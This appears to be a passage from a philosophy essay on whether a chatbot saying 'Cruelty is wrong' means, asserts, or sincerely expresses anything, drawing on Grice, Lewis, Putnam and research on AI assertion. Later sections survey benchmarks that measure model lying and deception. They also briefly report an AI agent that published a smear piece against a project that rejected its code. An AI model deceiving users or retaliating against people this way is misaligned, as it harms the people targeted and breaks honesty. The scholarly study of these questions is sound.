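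Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, offer another explanation, suggesting that the ants say nothing partly because they don't intend to produce speech. Since ants lack both the intention and the history, the example can't show which of them matters.

The view that meaning depends on intention goes back to Paul Grice, who proposed in 1957 that to mean something is to intend to affect an audience by getting it to recognize that intention. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue along these lines that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions.

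In their main example, a woman called Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about that. But most people would judge that she said something false. Her intention seems to decide which of the two words "bat" she used, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

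"Wrong" may be ambiguous in a similar way. If Toppinen is right, people sometimes use it to condemn an act and sometimes just to describe the standards of their society. When a person says that cruelty is wrong, her intention seems to settle which she is doing. For a model without intentions, only the conversation could settle it. The user asked whether the boys' treatment of the cat mattered, which favours reading the reply as condemnation. But that is an inference, and Sita's listeners made a reasonable inference too.

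Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue more generally that a speaker's beliefs and intentions connect a string of marks or sounds with a particular language. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and any string of them could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Something must connect the string with English, and even with one variety of English, since a "boot" may be part of a car in London but is footwear in Toronto. The beliefs and intentions can be implicit, so a child who has never thought about conventions can have them.

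If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a chatbot's output has only "ersatz" meaning. Readers pretend that a competent speaker of English produced it, and interpret it accordingly. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in the reply. A reader takes it to mean the animal because she is more likely to learn something that way. A reader who took it to mean sports equipment would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood, which is hard to believe.

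Stone and Stojnić use slips of the tongue to argue that words don't need matching intentions. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family *Felidae*, but says "Rats belong to the family *Felidae*." She has said something false and loses the point, although she never intended to say "rats". In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she has followed the words correctly.

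The examples establish less than Stone and Stojnić need. The contestant and the doctor both intended to say something in English, so a defender of intentions can still hold that this general intention is enough. No slip of the tongue can refute this view, because people who make slips are trying to speak.

But the contestant's slip still needs an explanation, since her general intention to speak English doesn't determine whether she said "rats" or "cats". On Stone and Stojnić's account, she said "rats" because her brain selected that word's entry in her mental dictionary. She had acquired the entry from other speakers, who had acquired it from others, and so on back to whoever coined the word. Something similar happens in a model. During training, it gradually comes to represent "racket" differently near words like "tennis" than near words like "din", and the active representation affects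 what the model produces next.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the text is about animals or sport. This is true only of the first step, when the system looks up each piece of text. Later layers adjust the representation to fit the context, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models distinguish quite fine differences of meaning. This answers the claim about encoding but doesn't show that a model intends one meaning rather than another.

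Hattiangadi and Schoubye further object to the idea that models are sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same internal numbers as one trained on English, and would produce the same strings. So the model is sensitive to patterns in the text and not to its meaning.

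But a photocopier would also make identical copies of a page of English and an identical-looking page of English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that each photocopy keeps the meaning of its original. A defender of descent can likewise say that one model produces English and the other English*, because different people wrote the texts behind them. The better objection is that a photocopier preserves a whole text that somebody meant, while a model makes new combinations of words. The disagreement is then about whether words keep their meaning when a model recombines them, and the English* thought experiment doesn't help to settle that.

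### Lewis's conditions for a convention

Even if a model can inherit English words, it may seem unable to follow the conventions that give them meaning. David Lewis gave the most influential account of such conventions in 1969, to explain how people can have a convention without ever agreeing on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" who meet and agree to call a cow a cow. David Hume had already described two men who row a boat in time without promising to, because each expects the other to keep time.

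For Lewis, a language pairs sentences with meanings, and a population uses a language when its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a truthful speaker as one who utters a sentence only if she believes what it means, and a trusting hearer as one who believes what the sentences he hears mean. Expressivists can adapt this account, though Lewis didn't design it for them. If believing that cruelty is wrong *is* disapproving of cruelty, a truthful speaker says "Cruelty is wrong" only if she disapproves of it.

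The table applies Lewis's six conditions to a model that, by supposition, disapproves of nothing.

| Lewis's condition, applied to English | Does the model meet it for "Cruelty is wrong"? |
|---|---|
| Speakers are truthful and trusting in English | No, because truthfulness with this sentence requires disapproval |
| They believe that the others are truthful and trusting | Only if it has beliefs about other speakers |
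| That belief gives each of them a reason to be truthful and trusting | Only if it can have reasons for what it does |
| They prefer general conformity to slightly less than general conformity | Only if it has preferences |
| Some other language could have served instead | Yes, because this is a fact about the alternatives to English |
| All of this is common knowledge among them | Only if it has knowledge of what others know |

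So the model isn't a party to the convention for "wrong", even if it has many beliefs. It might still be a party to the convention for "grass", since using that word truthfully requires only a belief about grass.

However, Lewis's conditions define when a population has a convention, allowing for a few exceptions, and English speakers had theirs long before chatbots existed. Whether the convention also covers marks or sounds produced by something outside the population is a separate question. It must cover some of them, because the words on a sign or from a loudspeaker have their English meanings, though neither device meets any of the conditions that concern the mind.

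Stone and Stojnić compare a language model with a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves although the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules. The comparison holds even though programmers built the rules of chess into the program and nobody wrote the rules of English into the model. Developers trained the model to continue text by people who were following the rules of English, and its output conforms to them for that reason. A model whose output matched English only by chance would be in the same position as the ants.

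Lewis's conditions may be too strict even for people. Tyler Burge pointed out that the members of an isolated community might believe that theirs is the only possible language. The last two conditions require speakers to know that they have an alternative. These people wouldn't know that, yet they would surely be speaking their language. *Language Use Without Conventions* mentions French people who thought that their language was innate. If they had been right, they would still have been speaking French.

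### Founders and later users

Locke would deny that something outside the convention can produce meaningful English. In his view, a person's words can be signs only of ideas in that person's own mind. Words used for ideas the speaker lacked would be signs of "he knows not what", and people who repeat words without having the ideas speak "no otherwise than parrots do". Locke admits that people often suppose they are using a word in its common sense, but denies that this makes it a sign of anyone else's idea.

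Locke's account makes each person's vocabulary too private. He describes a child who has noticed only the colour of gold, and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail "gold". By Locke's standard, the child has applied the word correctly to his own idea. Any parent would say that the child had misunderstood what "gold" means, which is possible only if the correct use of the word depends partly on how other people use it.

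Jackson and Pettit use Locke's remark mainly to explain how a convention begins. To found the practice of calling square things "square", people had to take something to be square on some occasion. Jackson and Pettit, citing Lewis, suggest that founding it also takes a web of beliefs about what other speakers believe. They expect later speakers to try to conform and to assume that others are doing so too. But even if the founders had to be able to recognize squares, or disapproval, it doesn't follow that everyone who ever uses the word must be able to.

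Their example of "Fred", the word for an unseen shape, suggests that the founders may be enough. The woman who agrees to use the word can't apply it herself, but if her friend tells her "The table should be Fred", she can repeat this to a carpenter who knows the shape, and he can make the right table. Her words convey her friend's meaning even though she doesn't know what it is.

"Fred" is a word for a shape, and words for expressing feelings might be different. "Ouch" is a useful test, though this argument is neither Locke's nor Jackson and Pettit's. A few people are born unable to feel pain. Suppose one of them, Clara, learned "ouch" by watching others. She shuts her finger in a door at work and says "Ouch" because she doesn't want to explain her condition again. A colleague fetches ice. He understands the word correctly, though he is wrong to think her finger hurts. Clara knows the word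 as well as he does, and could explain its use to a child who said "Ouch" whenever someone gave him a biscuit.

If this is right, a word can conventionally express a state that the person using it could never have. That is evidence against the view that speakers must at least be capable of the states their words express, a view that the cases of lying did not rule out.

Clara is only a partial match for the model, because she can recognize pain in other people and intends to use "ouch" as they do. A doll that plays a recorded "Ouch" when a child drops it can do neither and still produces the English word, but a manufacturer chose the recording. A model may lack the capacity for the attitude, the ability to recognize it and any intention to use English, and nobody chose its sentence. Clara and the doll show that a token can be English when some of these conditions are missing, but they don't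 show that it can be English when all of them are missing.

The reason to think it can is that Clara, the doll and the model all got their words from people who used them to express something. Without such a connection, intention doesn't help. Stone and Stojnić observe that someone who had never encountered English, but happened to scratch the letters of "racket" on a stone, would not have written an English word, whatever he had in mind. This suggests that a word's descent matters more than the writer's intention, but it doesn't prove that descent is enough.

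### Deferring about elms and deferring about wrongness

Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. Putnam argued that when they say "elm" they still refer to elms, because they defer to people who can tell the difference. This is awkward for Lewis's account, because if most speakers confuse the two trees, their regular practice doesn't by itself show that "elm" means elm. Jackman raises a general problem of this kind for Lewis. Deference to experts can help determine the meaning where the speakers' own practice doesn't.

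Deference might also connect a model's "wrong" with disapproval. Kripke thought that people who borrow a name must intend to use it as the person they heard it from did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has stopped borrowing it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a model, having no intentions, can't borrow at all. But the intention matters in Kripke's example because the aardvark's owner could either keep the old use of the name or start a new one. A photocopier can't start a new use, so its copies keep the old one by default.

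Unlike photocopiers, models sometimes introduce names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts. It described a "Marion Starlight" who fits Robespierre. The model presumably had no earlier use of the name for Robespierre to inherit, which Lederman and Mahowald take as some evidence that models have intentions. Stone and Stojnić disagree. They argue that if a friend playing the same game had been thinking of Paul Barras and misremembered the history, her text would still have been about Robespierre. Either way, "wrong" isn't an invented word, and nothing about a chatbot's "Cruelty is wrong" suggests a new use of it.

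A more serious difficulty is that a deferential use of "wrong" would not express disapproval. Someone who defers to experts about elms means, roughly, "the tree that experts call an elm", and she succeeds in talking about elms. But someone who used "wrong" to mean "what people around here call wrong" would only be describing their standards. It might seem that a model can use "wrong" only in this deferential sense.

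The difficulty comes from confusing two kinds of deference. A person can defer to others about what a word is for without deferring to them about when to apply it. Elvis, who thought that "Sorry" expressed shame, was wrong because English speakers use it for regret. Their practice determined what his word expressed, but he didn't defer to them about whether to apologize to Priscilla. Similarly, other people's practice can make "wrong" a word for disapproval without turning "Cruelty is wrong" into a remark about what they disapprove of. Training influences both what a model's words are for and which acts it applies them to, but "Cruelty is wrong" and "People call cruelty wrong" still have different uses in the text the model learned from.

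So deference, or plain inheritance if models can't defer, can probably connect "wrong" with a kind of attitude, as it connects "elm" with a kind of tree. That connection is enough to let someone who can't recognize elms talk about them, because the trees exist whether or not she recognizes them. But nobody can come to disapprove of something this way. Other people's regret explains why Elvis's "Sorry" was a word for regret, but it didn't make him sorry.

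## Whether a model that says "cruelty is wrong" is insincere, lying or neither

A minister who announces that bribery is wrong but doesn't mind bribery is a hypocrite. "Hypocrite" sounds like the wrong word for a chatbot that produces "Cruelty is wrong" without minding cruelty, even though the chatbot seems to fit the same description.

Whether "insincere" or "lying" fits the model depends on three questions that people easily confuse: whether anyone performed a speech act in producing the sentence, if so whether that act was an assertion, and whether whoever performed it could have been sincere or insincere. Someone who mutters in her sleep performs no speech act. A guest who says "Thanks" for a jumper performs one, perhaps insincerely, but asserts nothing. A student who repeats her lecturer's account of the Civil War in an exam makes assertions, according to Moran, but perhaps neither sincerely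 nor insincerely. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning, there is nothing in it to assert.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Williams and Bayne think the case that chatbots make assertions deserves consideration. People use chatbots because the output is informative often enough, so informing people is arguably part of what the output is for. Chatbots also seem to switch between asserting, asking, warning and pretending. Users who complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" mean that it presented a falsehood as fact, and they don't make this complaint about a short story they asked for. Chatbots also usually defend an answer when challenged, give reasons for it and withdraw it if the reasons fail, as we expect of people who assert things.

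Most of this applies to "Cruelty is wrong" too, since a user who asks why will get reasons. It is less clear what information the sentence gives. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that only an entity whose outputs have "descriptive functions" can assert. Models without fine-tuning fail this requirement, but models tuned for correctness may meet it. It is easier to understand what makes a sentence correct when it is about capital cities than when it is about cruelty, especially if expressivists are right that moral sentences don't describe anything. But the requirement applies to the speaker, not to each sentence. A plumber who can describe boilers can still make assertions when she talks about bribery, and a chatbot that meets the requirement by describing Spain would still meet it when it talks about cruelty.

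A more familiar objection is that assertion requires attitudes. Some early accounts held that people can assert only what they believe. Williams and Bayne reject this as too strong, because people can insincerely assert things they don't believe. A landlord who calls a boiler safe without believing it has still asserted that it is safe. So a model's lack of disapproval doesn't by itself prevent it from asserting that cruelty is wrong.

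Perhaps a speaker must at least be *capable* of believing or disbelieving what she says. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe", and that machines make assertions only in an impoverished sense.

Suppose a model has beliefs about geography but cannot disapprove of anything or tolerate anything. If expressivists accept the capacity requirement, they must say that this model could assert that Madrid is the capital of Spain but not that cruelty is wrong. For expressivists, believing that cruelty is wrong is disapproving of it, so the model could neither believe nor disbelieve that cruelty is wrong. This result is odd because the model would defend both sentences in the same way.

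The requirement is probably too strong in this form. If a prisoner who has never been able to disapprove of anything tells a parole board that cruelty is wrong, he has surely asserted it, and insincerely. He can't have the attitude, but he can control whether his words match his mind, since he could have told the board that he doesn't disapprove of cruelty. This control is closer to what Bernard Williams meant.

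Williams and Bayne answer the objection by arguing that attitudes may come in degrees and that models may have states somewhat like beliefs. They cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Todd and colleagues found internal states that trigger tasks such as translating into Spanish, and these states may function partly as intentions do. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!"

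None of this is evidence that a model disapproves of anything, even slightly. A model could track the truth of statements about Madrid without disapproving of cruelty. Williams and Bayne also suggest that understanding "wrong" depends less on having senses than understanding "red" does, so a model might understand the word fairly well. But the prisoner also understands the word, so understanding it isn't evidence of disapproval.

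Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that speech acts can come in degrees, since a person either makes a bet or doesn't. That seems right about bets, because a bookmaker has to know whether to pay. It is harder to insist on a sharp line with toddlers. A toddler whose father tells him to apologize to his sister may say "Sorry" while still furious with her and feeling no regret. His father would hardly call him insincere, because he is still learning what the word is for. If chatbots are proto-asserters, their moral sentences may likewise lack the usual attitude without being insincere.

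Butlin and Viebahn think that even a well-tuned model cannot assert, because assertion is a social practice with norms and nobody can sanction the model for breaking them. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, hearers must keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgment. But a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaints button would also meet those two requirements, and it doesn't assert the temperature. The thermometer has no interests, so losing credibility can't be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system probably needs to be conscious, or to care about something, to have interests. They see little reason to think that current chatbots are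 conscious or care about anything.

A model that disapproves of nothing may well care about nothing. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a model that cares about nothing asserts nothing when it produces "Cruelty is wrong", so it cannot be making an insincere assertion. But a speaker can lack disapproval and still care about other things, as a swindler can care a great deal about his credibility and not at all about cruelty.

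### Whether the model is always insincere

Suppose that chatbots do assert things. Philosophers' accounts of sincerity then give different results for a model without attitudes.

| Account of sincerity | What it asks of the speaker | Result for "Cruelty is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's condition | Being in the state that the act expresses | The model is insincere |
| Ridge's condition | Believing that one is in the state one takes the act to express | The model is not sincere, unless it wrongly believes that it disapproves of cruelty |
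| Spontaneity | Speaking openly, without inhibition | The model holds nothing back, but has no disapproval to be open about |
| Eriksson's communicative virtue | Also wanting the hearer to learn of that state, and having good reason to express it | The model is not sincere, unless it has such beliefs, wishes and reasons |

By Searle's condition, the model is insincere whenever it calls anything wrong, which makes the charge of insincerity nearly useless. The minister's insincerity distinguishes him from his honest colleagues, and he could correct it by saying what he really thinks. The model, however, would be just as insincere if it said that cruelty was fine, assuming that this sentence expresses tolerance. Since none of its moral verdicts could be sincere, calling one insincere only repeats that the model has no attitudes.

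Eriksson takes from Bernard Williams the idea that sincerity is a kind of spontaneity. On this view, people reveal what they think when they don't censor themselves, and they have to adjust what they say to be insincere. A model that picks one word after another isn't censoring an opinion. It looks more like an insincere speaker when it generates intermediate text before replying. For example, it might write in that text that unravelling an aunt's scarf is harmless but that the user wants to hear otherwise, and then call it wrong in the reply. But the mismatch is between two pieces of text, and neither needs to match an attitude the model holds.

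The prisoner shows that a speaker can be insincere without being able to have the attitude his words express. He is insincere because he knows, more or less, what his own mind is like and chooses words that hide it. A model that had beliefs about itself and intended to hide its indifference would be insincere for the same reason, even if it could never disapprove of anything. A model without such beliefs and intentions is better called neither sincere nor insincere, which Ridge's distinction between insincerity and mere non-sincerity allows.

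Kasirzadeh and Gabriel described this difficulty early on, in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Their five kinds of utterance include assertives, such as "It's raining", which represent how things are, and expressives, such as thanks and apologies, which express a speaker's state of mind. They think we have reason to be wary of expressives from language models, with some exceptions that depend on context. Either we attribute mental states to the system, if only hypothetically, or we make a category error, because a chatbot is not the sort of thing that might have feelings. If it is a category error, calling the model sincere is as mistaken as calling it insincere.

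Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of an expressive is a chatbot's "I'm so angry right now." In expressivists' terms, that sentence *reports* anger, so it is false if the chatbot isn't angry. "Cruelty is wrong" is harder to classify, because it looks like an assertive but, if expressivists are right, works like an expressive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that assertives commit speakers to what they believe, but they evaluate a chatbot's "It's raining" by checking the weather, without first settling whether the chatbot has beliefs. An expressivist who accepts parity can ask them to evaluate "Cruelty is wrong" in the same way, even if the chatbot disapproves of nothing. They could answer that the weather is a standard for judging "It's raining" that doesn't depend on the chatbot's beliefs, and that a pure expressivist has no similar standard for "Cruelty is wrong".

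### Speaking for a company

Perhaps the model asserts nothing, but somebody asserts things through it. People often act through others, as when a jury announces its verdict through a foreperson (Garcia-Godinez 2026, *Proxy Responsibility*). A foreperson who voted to acquit and lost is not insincere when she says "Guilty", because she is speaking for the jury. Likewise, when a company asserts through its chatbot that cruelty is wrong, by Searle's condition the assertion is sincere if the company disapproves of cruelty, even if the chatbot doesn't.

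A company can perhaps disapprove of something. Its board might adopt a policy against cruelty to animals and stop buying from farms that break it. In that case, the company holds the attitude that its chatbot's sentence expresses. But no board has a policy on every moral question a chatbot might address, such as whether it is wrong to unravel a scarf. If the company asserts every moral sentence its chatbot produces, it has insincerely asserted many claims that nobody there has heard of, some of which probably contradict each other.

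It seems more natural to say that the company didn't assert the machine's sentences. Nickel, who first proposed the proxy view of machine speech, compares the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The request is the father's because he decided what to buy. Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chatbot conversation has nobody in the father's position. Green and Michel offer a better candidate for that role, a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines and endorses whatever it issues. This endorsement can make the department answerable for the fines, but it can't supply an attitude, because promising to stand behind whatever a machine says doesn't make anyone disapprove of bribery.

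Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty for the proxy view. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit for that person's assertion, whereas a spokesperson who can choose her own words makes assertions about what her employer believes. A talking clock might be a conduit, and Arora's version of the proxy view counts talking clocks as making proxy assertions. A chatbot is more like the spokesperson, because nobody wrote its sentence in advance. But then "Cruelty is wrong" would amount to "The company thinks cruelty is wrong", which is how a subjectivist would read the sentence, but with the company in place of the speaker.

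Sometimes a model has no obvious company to speak for. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) describes an AI agent that submitted code to an open-source project in February 2026. After the project rejected the code, the agent autonomously published a personalised smear piece. If a piece like that accuses its target of behaving badly, it is hard to name anyone who made the accusation through the agent.

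Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the proxy view cannot explain who answers for what a chatbot says. Assertions create obligations to particular people, so if a chatbot gives a user the wrong time for a film, somebody owes that user an apology or an excuse. Löhr thinks we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our notion of responsibility to include them, and favours broadening it. By contrast, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

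Even if someone accepts responsibility for the sentence "Cruelty is wrong", we don't know whose disapproval of cruelty would make it sincere. An editor can take responsibility for a columnist's moral claims, and defend them in public, without sharing the columnist's views.

### Chatbots as characters

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts that chatbot output is literally meaningless but denies that users are confused, because they are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks.

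The main example is ELIZA, a simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum. It played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR by repeating what patients typed and asking questions such as "How does that make you feel?" Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign that a program could easily produce delusions. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had thought the program was a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night.

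On this view, the user imagines a character who says that cruelty is wrong. The character disapproves of cruelty and is sincere within the fiction, but nobody outside it has asserted anything, so nobody there has been insincere. The model portrays disapproval the way an actor portrays anger. If a developer had the model play a hypocrite, the character would be insincere within the fiction.

People play some of these games to learn about the real world. Mallory compares chatbots with pocket calculators, whose users pretend to ask questions and get answers. The pretence gives them knowledge because the marks on the display reliably match the results of correct sums. A model's moral output may match only common opinion. If so, the user who asked whether the boys' behaviour mattered has learned what people generally think. A character's words can also lead her to disapprove of cruelty herself,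 as a novel might. Expressivists should find that easy to accept, since they think agreeing with a moral claim means sharing an attitude.

Williams and Bayne complain that fictionalism makes a chatbot no closer to a real speaker than a calculator is. The choice between make-believe and delusion is also problematic. Those are the main options if the output is meaningless, but if the words are English, a user can understand them and believe that nobody asserted them. Someone who finds "The bathroom is flooded" in a phrase book understands it without imagining that a bathroom is flooded.

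### Lying

Lying usually takes more than insincerity. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, describes a 1981 experiment in which Coleman and Kay varied three features of a typical lie: whether the claim was false, whether the speaker disbelieved it and whether she meant to deceive. Disbelief affected participants' judgments most and falsity least. When a speaker made a true claim that she disbelieved, intending to deceive, 70% of participants called it a lie. So most of them agreed with Bok, against Eriksson, that a lie need not be false.

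By the usual definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false. A model without attitudes doesn't disbelieve "Cruelty is wrong", just as a minister who has never thought about bribery doesn't disbelieve "Bribery is wrong". The sentence also isn't false, at least according to anyone who condemns cruelty. The model could still intend to deceive people about its own attitudes rather than about cruelty, which would make the sentence misleading but not a lie.

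On another view of lying, which The Conversation applies to ChatGPT, speakers invite others to trust them, and liars exploit that trust. ChatGPT can make that invitation only if it can take responsibility for what it says. If it can't, it can't lie about anything, including factual matters such as boilers.

A company can lie through a chatbot. Suppose a cosmetics firm sees nothing wrong with cruelty to animals but instructs its chatbot to tell customers that such cruelty is wrong. Nobody behind the sentence disapproves of cruelty, so the output is attitude-free, and the firm is telling an ordinary human lie, much as if it had printed the sentence on a label.

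Researchers who test models for lying need definitions they can measure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes in order to get someone to accept it. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer. By this standard, a model that consistently condemns cruelty "believes" that cruelty is wrong, and would lie if it called cruelty fine to please a sadistic user. This is a sensible way to separate lies from mistakes. But expressivists can't treat it as an account of real belief, because consistent answers would then be enough for disapproval, and a careful hypocrite can give consistent answers without disapproving. The benchmark presents its account of belief only as a working definition, and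 leaves open whether models believe things as people do.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) supplies the intention to mislead through the prompt, by instructing a model to mislead people or giving it a role such as a salesperson who must sell by any means. On questions whose answers the model knows, the paper defines the probability of lying as 1 minus the probability of a correct answer under those instructions. To use this measure for moral questions, researchers would first have to decide which moral answers are correct, and for an expressivist that means taking a moral stand.

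*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive when a receiver acts on it because of what it means, what it means is untrue, and we can describe the sender as benefiting. The sender doesn't need real beliefs or intentions. If "Cruelty is wrong" means that cruelty is wrong, the model isn't deceiving anyone who condemns cruelty. If it means that the speaker disapproves of cruelty, in the way that smoke means fire, then it is untrue, and a model instructed to win users' trust might count as deceptive. Expressivists can accept that result, because the sentence may be misleading evidence about its speaker without reporting anything about them.

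### Whether people say that machines lie

Kneer tested whether ordinary people apply the concept of lying to machines. He recruited 399 people in the United States for a preregistered online study and analysed the answers of 333. Participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want visitors. When a guest asks to see her, Ken says that she is not in the hotel. Some participants were told that Ken was an experienced human employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. The manager was in her office in half of the versions, and in the rest she had just gone out, so Ken's statement was accidentally true.

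| Judgment | Human, false claim | Robot, false claim | Human, true claim | Robot, true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | about 83% | about 85% | about 97% | about 78% |

The figures for intention are converted from the regression estimates. The difference between 75% and 64% was not statistically significant. When the claim was true, participants were significantly less willing to say the robot intended to deceive. They blamed the robot about as much as the human in both versions.

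Kneer concludes that people apply the concept of lying to machines and humans in the same way in this kind of case. But participants read a story in which the robot explicitly "thinks" the manager is in, so they didn't have to decide whether a robot can have beliefs. We therefore can't infer much from the result about a machine that has none. The result suggests people think a speaker can lie without being human, but they may still think a speaker needs a mind to lie.

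Andres Rosero led a later study, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, that comes closer to the attitude-free case. It distinguishes lies about the outside world from two kinds of deception about the robot itself, hiding a capacity or state it has and suggesting one it lacks. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 participants each read one of three stories, and they rated hiding as the most deceptive and approved of it least. Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024) adds that 58% thought the lie about the outside world was justified, and that on average people disapproved of both kinds of deception about the robot.

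If a model deceives anyone by saying "Cruelty is wrong", it does so by suggesting that it has a mental state it lacks. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* explains that researchers disagree about whether a robot's show of emotion is deceptive. Some argue that it leaves people open to manipulation. Others see no deception if the display suits the context and the robot's design gives people accurate expectations of its abilities. A user who is convinced that chatbots feel nothing has accurate expectations, so the sentence is unlikely to deceive her about the model.

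*Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) describes a survey of 220 people about deceptive behaviour by ChatGPT and interviews with 12 of them. The published version, *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports that users became more cautious after encountering deceptive information but trusted the technology more when they saw advantages in using it. Users could respond in both ways without thinking that ChatGPT meant to deceive them, since people also become cautious about a faulty map.

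*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) asked 975 participants to rate 26 entities, including AI systems. They rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. They rated AI systems in general somewhat higher on planning and acting, between inanimate objects and ants. People may therefore find it easier to believe that a machine deliberately gave false information than that it has, or hides, a feeling about cruelty.

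A new version of the hotel story could test this. A guest asks Ken whether it is wrong to leave a dog in a hot car, and Ken, who has no feelings about dogs, says that it is. Participants might call Ken insincere when he is a human receptionist but hesitate when he is a robot, although he is equally indifferent in both cases. That would suggest that people apply the word "insincere" only to speakers who could have cared.
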